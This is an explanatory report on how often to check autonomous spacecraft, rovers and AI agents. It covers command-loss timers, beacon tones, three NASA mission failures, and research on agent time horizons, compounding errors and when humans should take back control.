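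Safe mode does not help if the spacecraft cannot receive instructions. Engineers therefore include a command-loss timer, which counts down from a set value and restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software treats this as a possible radio failure and tries a list of remedies, such as switching to a backup receiver or a different antenna.

The timer has to run longer than any planned silence. If controllers set it to a week, they must send a command at least once a week, even if they have no work for the spacecraft. Before the Sun interrupts communication with Mars, they have to allow for two or three weeks of silence. But a long setting means a long wait before the timer runs out when a receiver has failed.

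In April 1978, Voyager 2's controllers had sent no commands for a week, so the timer ran out and the software switched to the backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The controllers got the main receiver working again, but it soon failed permanently. They then had to wait another week for the timer to switch the spacecraft to the backup again, which they learned to use despite its fault.

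### Checking with a single tone

A full report from deep space requires time on a large antenna and people to read the report. Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998 to test new technology, tried a cheaper check. According to JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, software on the probe assessed its overall health and selected one of four radio tones to show how urgently it needed contact. A small antenna with a cheap receiver could pick up the tone.

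The least urgent tone meant everything was normal. The second meant something interesting but not urgent had happened, and controllers could make contact when convenient. The third meant they had to make contact within a certain time, before the probe's condition got worse, and the fourth meant there was an emergency. If a tone called for contact, the probe would send a short summary of what had happened since the last full report.

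The designers hoped to replace several long contacts each week with a few minutes of listening each day and a full report every few weeks. The experiment completed its required tests by June 1999, so the method worked in flight.

A beacon greatly reduces the resources needed for a check, and under the square-root rule, a check that needs a hundredth of the resources should happen ten times as often. But a beacon can report only problems that the onboard software can recognize, so an occasional full report provides a wider audit. This is the same combination of simple and thorough checks described earlier for shutdown valves. It also helps if the probe sends a tone when all is well, because if it transmitted only in trouble, its controllers could not tell a healthy probe from a dead one.

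New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, depends on beacons much more heavily. Its controllers put it into hibernation for long parts of its journey, leaving much of the craft unpowered and spinning it slowly to keep it stable. According to Spaceflight Now, this reduces wear on the electronics, lowers operating costs and frees antenna time for other missions. The flight computer stays on to monitor the craft, and sends a green tone if all is well or a red one if it detects a problem it needs help with.

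Lakdawalla (2007) wrote that ground stations would check the tone twice a week during the early hibernations, but by 2017 they checked it once a week, on Mondays. NASA described seven possible tones that year, from green to various shades of red for different problems. The craft also sent fuller data on its health about once a month. On the way to Pluto, the plan was to wake it for about two months a year for checks and calibration.

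Distance adds little to the exposure time. In June 2026, New Horizons was 9.5 billion kilometres away, so a signal took 8.8 hours each way. If a fault occurs just after one tone and shows in the next a week later, and the controllers respond at once, their command arrives 7 days and 17.6 hours after the fault, with signal travel making up about a tenth of that time.

By late 2014, New Horizons had spent 1,873 days in 18 hibernation periods, the longest lasting 202 days, according to the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI). The team saw only a handful of red beacons in that time. NASA reported that the craft woke in good health in June 2026 from its longest hibernation yet, which had lasted nearly a year.

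This is good evidence that weekly tones can be enough for a craft coasting through empty space with most of its equipment off, when few things can go wrong and most of them get worse slowly. The record does not show whether weekly tones would be enough for the same craft during a flyby, when far more can go wrong and there is no second chance, or whether monthly tones would have worked just as well during the cruise.

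### How much of Perseverance's driving is autonomous

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance* reports that the rover drove more than 90 percent of that distance autonomously, between waypoints that human planners chose. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* puts the autonomous share at about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity, which had an earlier version of the same navigation system, AutoNav.

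The 90 percent includes some driving in which the rover made few decisions, because Verma and colleagues count a drive as autonomous if the rover is at least mapping the terrain, even if it does not use the map to choose its path. Their figures up to September 2024 divide the distance as follows.

| What the rover does | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Finds hazards and drives around them | 75 percent | Yes |
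| Finds hazards and stops before them | 0.6 percent | Yes |
| Follows the path from Earth and builds a map without acting on it | 15 percent | Yes |
| Follows the path from Earth and measures its position with pictures | 8 percent | No |
| Follows the path from Earth without either | 1 percent | No |

The share in the first row had hardly changed by December 2025, when Maimone and colleagues reported it as 75.28 percent. Three quarters is therefore the better estimate of how much of the distance the rover steers itself, and people still set the waypoints and forbidden zones for that part.

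Autonomy lets the team assign more driving at each check. In June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, avoiding hazards by itself for 403 of them. JPL gives an earlier record of 700 metres (2,296 feet) for the longest drive without human review. That was about twice the rover's best single-day distance at the time, so the drive must have lasted more than one sol.

For two months in 2024, the rover was in terrain too complex for AutoNav, and people planned each drive only as far as they could see. Those drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives. Part of the difference is due to the terrain, which was also harder for the human drivers.

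The team then allowed AutoNav to plan routes on steeper ground by raising the limit on predicted tilt from 16 degrees to 20 and later to 24. They ran thousands of simulated drives before the last increase. After it, AutoNav planned routes over slopes it had previously ruled out and no longer stopped for lack of a permitted path, but slip cut short four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264.

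Engineers are equally cautious with new software. When an update was due in August 2025, they had not finished testing it, because they had taken motors out of the test rover on Earth for another experiment. They tested every driving-software change that could not be turned off, and left the untested features disabled after the update. Some of those features were still untested when Maimone and his colleagues wrote their paper.

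Teams have left Curiosity and Perseverance alone for a sol or a weekend at a time over many years, with careful testing beforehand and many onboard limits. Nobody has compared identical rovers on Mars checked at different intervals, so we cannot tell how much longer the intervals could safely be, or how much each precaution contributes. We also have little evidence of how a less thoroughly tested machine would do on the same schedule.

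### Routes planned by an AI model

In December 2025, JPL let an AI model do part of the drivers' work by choosing the waypoints for two Perseverance drives (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). The model, Anthropic's Claude, can interpret images as well as text. It examined orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

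According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the plan, the engineers ran the commands through a simulation they use every day, with more than 500,000 variables, to predict the rover's position and any hazards along the way. They also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL's announcement, by contrast, says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without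 their input.

Perseverance had its usual protections during both drives, so the drives' success reflects the model, simulation, reviewers and onboard software together. Two drives are too few to show how reliable the model's routes are. If three in ten routes failed, two drives in a row would still have a 49 percent chance of succeeding. Neither JPL nor Anthropic compares the model's routes with human drivers' routes over the same ground.

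According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time. This would not by itself give the team more than one opportunity per sol to send commands, but it could reduce the number of restricted sols if the rest of the plan has to wait for the route. Each hour saved would let the team start an hour later and still finish in time. Because the rover's schedule shifts 40 minutes later each day, that hour would let them keep up with the rover for another day or two.

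## Spacecraft failures that routine checks did not show

Weekly tones and daily reports protect a spacecraft only if they reveal faults early enough to be corrected. In three cases from 1999 and 2006, a fault was present before routine checks gave any clear sign of it. NASA lost two of the spacecraft, but ground staff noticed the problem with the third in time. Investigators and engineers recorded enough detail to reconstruct when each error was introduced, what later checks showed, and whether anyone could still have corrected it.

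Such cases show how an error can stay hidden, but not how often this happens or how many errors the same checks caught. Investigators following NASA's *GSFC-HDBK-8700*, a handbook for review boards, start from an undesired or unexpected event and trace it back to its cause. A board is unlikely to meet over a wrong command that a colleague caught before it was sent, or a corrupted value that the spacecraft never used. Investigators also know which warning mattered, whereas the people on duty had to pick it out from harmless ones. All three cases involved conventional software, so they are no guide to how often learned systems fail.

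### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor operated for ten years. Its two redundant control systems each held a copy of the same settings, including the direction to point the main antenna in contingency mode, the craft's version of safe mode. In September 2005, operators updated this direction in the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but a full memory readout later revealed it, and the operators decided to remove it.

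In June 2006, Mars Global Surveyor's operators sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. According to the review board's preliminary report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), this disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the direction the antenna was set to point in an emergency. Neither change had any effect until November.

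| Date | What happened on the spacecraft | What controllers saw |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | The correction corrupts two settings | Nothing wrong |
| 2 November, before a contact | A routine command drives a solar array against its hard stop | Nothing yet |
| 2 November, 13-minute contact | The software has diagnosed a stuck array and switched to a backup controller | Many alarms, but no sign of immediate danger |
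| About two hours later | The antenna points away from Earth | No normal signal |
| Within about 12 hours | Both batteries run down | No normal signal |

The false diagnosis of a stuck array put the craft into contingency mode, which turned one battery towards the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not supply the whole craft alone. Controllers could see none of this because the second corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth.

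The hidden period, the time before a check could reveal the error, was about five months for anyone relying on routine reports. After that, the controllers had about 12 hours to save the craft. This was many times the round-trip delay and might have been enough if they had known what was wrong. Hours after the alarms, radio science equipment on Earth recorded a signal from the craft that was too weak for the main receivers, but the team did not discover the recording until the following week.

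A second full readout of the memory after the June upload, compared with the values it should have held, would probably have revealed the error five months before it did any harm. More frequent contacts between June and November would not have revealed it, because the craft would still have appeared healthy. A longer contact on 2 November would probably not have helped either, once the antenna had turned away.

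The board concluded that the operators had followed their procedures, but that these were not thorough enough to catch such errors. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, it recommended that teams thoroughly review non-routine changes to stored data before uploading them and check whether contingency modes could overheat a spacecraft. The board also thought the mission should have periodically reviewed whether its control settings still suited the craft. NASA had reduced the budget and staff as it extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that they can increase risk.

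The earlier formulas for check intervals assume that corrections do no harm. In this case, the memory readout found a real but harmless discrepancy, and the attempt to correct it led to the loss of the spacecraft. Suppose a spacecraft has 20,000 hours of useful work ahead of it and each correction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it. Each correction then loses two hours of work on average, so operators should leave alone any error that would waste less time than that.

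### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels, which gradually sped up because sunlight pushed unevenly on its single, off-centre solar array. Small thrusters fired from time to time so the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so navigators needed to know the size of every push.

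A program on the ground used the spacecraft's data to calculate the push from each thruster firing. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program gave the results in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had not told the navigators that they had dropped a plan to flip the craft daily, which would have cancelled the effect of sunlight on it.

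For the first four months, the program's files had format errors, so the navigators estimated the effect of the thruster firings from emails about them. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week, they could tell that the files understated the effect, but no one had explained the discrepancy when the craft reached Mars in September.

The tracking method made the error look small. Navigators measured the craft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the push from each thruster firing was sideways. Suppose a firing changes the craft's velocity by 10 millimetres per second, at 80 degrees to the line of sight. Only 1.7 millimetres per second of that change shows in the signal. Navigators using the faulty file would have expected 0.4, so they would have seen a discrepancy of 1.3 millimetres per second,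 while the sideways error was 7.6. The sideways errors gradually lowered the craft's path past Mars.

As the craft approached, Mars's gravity began to bend its path, which made its position easier to determine. The estimated distance of its closest approach fell as a result.

| When navigators made the estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| 8 September, planning the last scheduled course correction | 226 km |
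| 15–23 September, after that correction | 150–170 km |
| 23 September, about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The craft could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres above Mars. On 23 September it fired its main engine to enter orbit. Controllers lost its signal 49 seconds earlier than predicted as it passed behind the planet, and they never regained contact.

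More frequent Doppler measurements would have had the same limitation, and the navigators had already noticed the discrepancy. They needed a different measurement and someone to find the cause. The spacecraft's software calculated the pushes in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have revealed the mistake.

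The navigators had raised the discrepancies informally, mostly by email, and the engineers who operated the spacecraft did not understand their concern. Four days after the loss, the navigators asked the engineers how they had modelled the pushes, and the wrong units were discovered two days later. The same conversation in April would have left more than five months to correct the course. The check had revealed an error, but the decision step of the response lag was still incomplete when the spacecraft was lost.

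Up to 15 September, the team could easily have corrected the path by using the right figures in its last scheduled course correction. After that, it could have raised the craft with an extra manoeuvre that the mission plan included for emergencies. The team discussed this shortly before arrival but had not completed the necessary analysis, tests or procedures. By then, the commands already running on the spacecraft left no time to send the manoeuvre, carry it out and check the result.

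The board's recommendations were for Mars Polar Lander, which was already on its way to Mars with some of the same people in charge. It advised the team to verify the units throughout the project, audit the data passed between navigators and engineers, compare the main navigation method with others, and prepare the equivalent emergency manoeuvre, with criteria for deciding whether to use it. NASA's *Mission Assurance During Mars Climate Orbiter Operations (1999)* (2000) extended one lesson to every flight project, recommending that each formally report every anomaly after launch and track it until it is resolved.

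### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1, the probe that tested the beacon tones, also tested a program called Remote Agent in May 1999. Controllers gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids or running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. One part of the program planned how to achieve them, another carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults. Its developers called it artificial intelligence, though they built it from hand-written models and search procedures rather than training data.

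| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 17 May, 11:04 | Remote Agent's test begins |
| Early Tuesday | The part that carries out plans stops working |
| Tuesday, about 7:00 | Ground staff realize that a command to stop the ion engine is missing |
| Tuesday afternoon | They end the run and identify the cause |
| Friday 21 May | Remote Agent runs for another six hours |

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces the stoppage to two threads, or sequences of instructions running side by side, that were each waiting for a signal from the other. Such a deadlock can arise if a signal arrives just after a thread has checked for new signals and found none, but before it starts waiting. The thread then waits for a signal that has already arrived. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the start of the wait a single step that nothing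 can interrupt.

A general health check might have missed the deadlock, because the probe was safe and the rest of Remote Agent was working normally. Ground staff noticed it because they knew what the software should do next. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a file of predicted events that listed the commands Remote Agent was due to issue. The software also sent a message to Earth for each significant event, so the team could quickly rule out other explanations, such as the loss of a single command. One of the team's displays marked overdue steps in colour, although it was sometimes misleading when messages were missing.

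The team also traced a discrepancy that turned out to be harmless. At the start of the test, the planner tried and rejected many more options than it had in a rehearsal on Earth. The team later found that the planner was solving a slightly different problem, because the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one used in the rehearsal. The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter could not have known in advance whether their discrepancy was harmless, which is a reason to trace even small discrepancies.

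Controllers had plenty of time to correct the deadlock. The probe was nearly 120 million kilometres away, so a round-trip signal took about 13 minutes, and the ion engine could keep running without immediate danger. Controllers could also switch off Remote Agent with a single command. Rayman explains in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that they first sent commands to learn more about its state, and avoided anything that might destroy the evidence.

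The team was already monitoring the experiment around the clock, so more frequent checks could have saved a few hours at most. Preventing the deadlock would have required a different kind of test before launch. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Remote Agent had run about 3,000 times on Earth without this deadlock. If flight conditions had matched those tests, the chance of it occurring in the next run would probably have been below 0.1 percent.

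Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that system-level tests on JPL's flight testbed ran for more than 300 hours. By the earlier calculation for error-free running time, 300 hours without a deadlock does not rule out a rate of one per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight would be 18 percent. The calculation assumes that conditions were the same in tests and flight, but testers had not anticipated the timing that caused the deadlock.

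Model checking examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program, so it does not depend on the right timing coming up by chance. In 1997, Havelund and his colleagues used it on part of Remote Agent and found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. Nobody applied the method to the part of the code that failed in flight until after the failure, when it quickly found the error.

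The method can miss errors that disappear when people simplify the program. Building the simplified version also took a lot of work in 1997, about 12 person-weeks. Bernard and colleagues nevertheless recommended such methods for the core of the software, because later missions could reuse the core and share the cost. They also advised designing the event messages early and relying on them during development, so that the messages would contain enough information when something went wrong in flight.

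### Deciding whether to use an untested repair

Remote Agent's developers quickly wrote a repair for the deadlock, but Deep Space 1's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They accepted the small risk of another deadlock and let the team run a new six-hour test, with a procedure ready in case one occurred. The deadlock did not recur, but a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong record of the ion engine's state. This separate fault did no harm, and the team achieved its remaining objectives.

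Mars Climate Orbiter's managers rejected the emergency manoeuvre for a similar reason, which NASA's *Inadequate MCO Contingency Maneuver Planning (1999)* (2000) identifies as a lack of adequate testing. But they risked the whole spacecraft by rejecting it, while Deep Space 1's managers risked only part of an experiment by doing without the repair. A manoeuvre with a 10 percent chance of destroying the orbiter would have been worth trying if the orbiter was more than 10 percent likely to be lost without it and the manoeuvre would otherwise have prevented that loss.

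The managers did not know how likely the loss was. The last estimate was still 30 kilometres above the survivable limit, but the estimates had fallen by 116 kilometres in about two weeks, so a further fall of 30 kilometres was quite plausible. The board criticized the team for not properly analysing how uncertain the spacecraft's path was.

Testing the manoeuvre during the nine-month cruise would have made that last decision much easier, because advance preparation does not add to the response lag. Deep Space 1's team held two dress rehearsals and wrote procedures for several possible failures before handing control to Remote Agent.

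## Measurements of how AI agents' errors arise and accumulate

The formulas for check intervals assume that errors arise at a constant rate and that a check reveals the true state of the work. El-Sayed and Schroeder could test the square-root rule against nearly a decade of computer failures, but no comparable record exists for AI agents. Since 2025, however, researchers have measured how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, whether one error makes another more likely, and how much damage builds up in documents that nobody reviews.

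### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. Paid professionals do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

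The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, both released in 2025. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

It is hard to measure how long people take on long tasks because somebody has to spend days doing them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Time-horizon estimates also depend more on the choice of statistical model as agents solve more of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20 percent.

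*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff, who scored them, considered none useful.

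A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can safely work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would need only four hours for a task that takes a person 16 hours. A supervisor would therefore have to convert the horizon into the agent's working time before using it to decide how often to check the agent.

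### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task cannot do a 16-hour task by treating it as two eight-hour tasks. His answer was that the agent may have the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon H,

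chance of success = 2^(−t/H)

This is the constant failure rate used in the interval formulas, with r = 0.69/H, where H is the agent's horizon. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail on average once every 23 hours of human task time.

The model also predicts that tasks an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing are 0.32 times as long as tasks it has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For a 99 percent chance, tasks should be about one seventieth as long as for a 50 percent chance.

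Ord's curve fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's in his informal comparison, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. It fitted people's results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would therefore give them a 6 percent chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that combining the results of people of different ability had changed the shape of the curve.

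### A falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate changes with task length. He fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes in which the risk of failure can rise or fall with age. If H is still the 50% horizon,

chance of success = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

The shape value κ is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls over time. At κ = 0.6, for example, the failure rate ten hours into a task is 40 percent of the rate after one hour.

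Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate, and put their typical κ at about 0.6.

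The table compares the two models for an agent with an illustrative horizon of 16 hours.

| Length of task for a human | Chance of success, constant rate | Chance of success, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9 percent | 98.9 percent |
| 14 minutes | 99.0 percent | 94.7 percent |
| 1 hour | 95.8 percent | 87.7 percent |
| 4 hours | 84.1 percent | 74.0 percent |
| 16 hours | 50 percent | 50 percent |
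| 64 hours | 6 percent | 20 percent |

With a falling rate, the agent does better on very long tasks than with a constant one, but worse on all tasks shorter than its horizon. The difference is greatest where a supervisor needs high reliability. Under the constant-rate model, the agent has at least a 99 percent chance of success on tasks that take a human up to about 14 minutes. That limit drops to about 50 seconds under the Weibull model with κ = 0.6, and to about 9 minutes with κ = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range.

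According to Ord, the 99% horizon from METR's own logistic curve is about 20 times as long as the Weibull model's, which would mean about 17 minutes in this example. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven of 14 language models better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better, so it is unclear from these fits which curve is right. The curves nearly coincide at moderate success rates but diverge on very short and very long tasks. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing them at a failure rate of about 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

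METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If 1 task in 100 has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, a perfect agent will appear 99% reliable.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. The 14-minute limit falls inside the range, where a supervisor can infer little about an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human.

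### Risk within a single run

These curves show how success varies across different tasks, short and long. They do not show when an agent is most likely to go wrong during a single run, so a falling failure rate does not justify watching the agent closely at first and then less often. Hamilton notes that longer tasks in the data also tend to be harder, so the effects of length and difficulty cannot be separated.

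Ord pointed out in 2025 that the overall failure rate would fall with time on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if the rate on each task were constant. Suppose an agent's horizon is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. It succeeds on 73 percent of one-hour tasks overall, so 27 percent of its attempts fail in the first hour. Going from 15-hour to 16-hour tasks reduces its successes by only 4 percent, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore falls across the mixture, although it stays constant within each run.

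METR's data show such differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a supervisor who knows only that a task falls in this range should expect a 50 percent chance of success. Once the agent has succeeded at that task, its chance of succeeding again would be 83 percent, but if it has failed once, its chance would be only 17 percent. A supervisor can therefore predict success much better from a trial run on the same kind of task than from the task's length.

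Success rates on real work decline similarly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. The last two columns of the table give the success rate on the longer tasks predicted from the rate on the shorter ones, assuming the longer tasks were twice as long on average.

| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Predicted, constant rate | Predicted, κ = 0.6 |
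|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23 percent | 13 percent | 5 percent | 11 percent |
| October | 46 percent | 35 percent | 21 percent | 31 percent |

Success fell more slowly with length than a constant rate predicts, as Hamilton found, but these tasks were mixed too. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Even in October, agents completed fewer than half of the real tasks of two to four hours, although METR's chart had reached its 16-hour limit months earlier. METR gives three likely reasons for such a gap: its tasks are well specified, they need no background knowledge of a particular project, and a program can score the results.

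### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Researchers have to follow a run step by step to find out whether the failure rate changes during it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

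All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual steps also fell during the run, so a constant failure rate could not explain the result.

The models might have become less accurate because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting the earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, while smaller ones had become less accurate. Accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.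 They suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Possible reasons are that their training rewarded them for getting tasks right and that the conversation left out their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the conversation helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

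The experiment suggests that correcting an agent's work may not be enough if its context still contains the mistake. A supervisor could restart the agent with the corrected files and without the old conversation, but the new run would also lose anything useful the agent had learned.

Reasoning also made individual steps much more reliable. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If steps fail independently, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Small changes in per-step accuracy greatly change how long an agent can work without a mistake. Under the same assumption, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9 percent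 right has an even chance of completing 693.

Real agents choose among many possible actions and can sometimes repair their mistakes, so the running-total task may not represent their work well. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also causes many failures in three more realistic agent benchmarks, but they caution that their results describe current models and may change with training.

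### Predicting errors from recent incidents

If one error makes another more likely, a supervisor should respond to an error by watching more closely for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this dependence between errors with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.02 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 0.25 an hour, an increase that fades with a time constant of two hours. Each error then directly causes another 0.5 errors on average, so one initial error leads to an average total of two, including itself. Immediately after an error, the rate is 0.27 an hour, or 13.5 times the normal rate. In the running example for the square-root rule, this would shorten the best interval between checks from 3.16 hours to about 52 minutes, and the interval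 would lengthen again as the effect faded.

Yan and colleagues looked for such clustering in two sets of records. The first, AgentLogs, contains sessions of coding agents working on GitHub projects. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already seen the source code containing that step. Yan and colleagues labelled errors like these in 163 sessions from five projects and tested their predictions on 78 sessions containing 52 errors. The second, ODCV-Bench, gives agents tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Its 950 runs contained 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures.

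For each dataset, they fitted one model whose predictions depended on earlier incidents and one whose predictions did not, then compared the two on data not used for fitting. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what happened, measured in nats.

| Prediction | Gain from knowing earlier incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, when errors occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
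| AgentLogs, when errors occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

Incident history improved every prediction, but the gain on ODCV-Bench was modest. About 30 of every 1,000 decisions failed, so the gain is roughly what a model would get from rating each failure 15 percent more probable without losing accuracy elsewhere.

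Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, they tried other versions of the model before the final test, and the intervals do not account for either problem. Their comparison models allowed for differences between projects or scenarios, but some sessions within a project may still have been harder than others. Errors would then cluster in the hard sessions even if no error caused another. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence of cause because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves. The cause matters less when deciding whether to check more closely after an error, because a recent error is a warning whether it leads to more errors or only reflects a hard session.

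Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which control could pass between an AI agent and a person who used AI assistance and checked its output. They trained a policy to decide how much the person should check and how urgently to hand over control. The score combines project quality with penalties for work, risk and handovers. All scores are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
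|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Human always in control | | −96.0 |
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The policy that used the timing of past incidents came close to the optimum. Without the timing, the learned policy did worse than leaving the human in control. Timing did not help two other learning algorithms, so the advantage depends on the training method.

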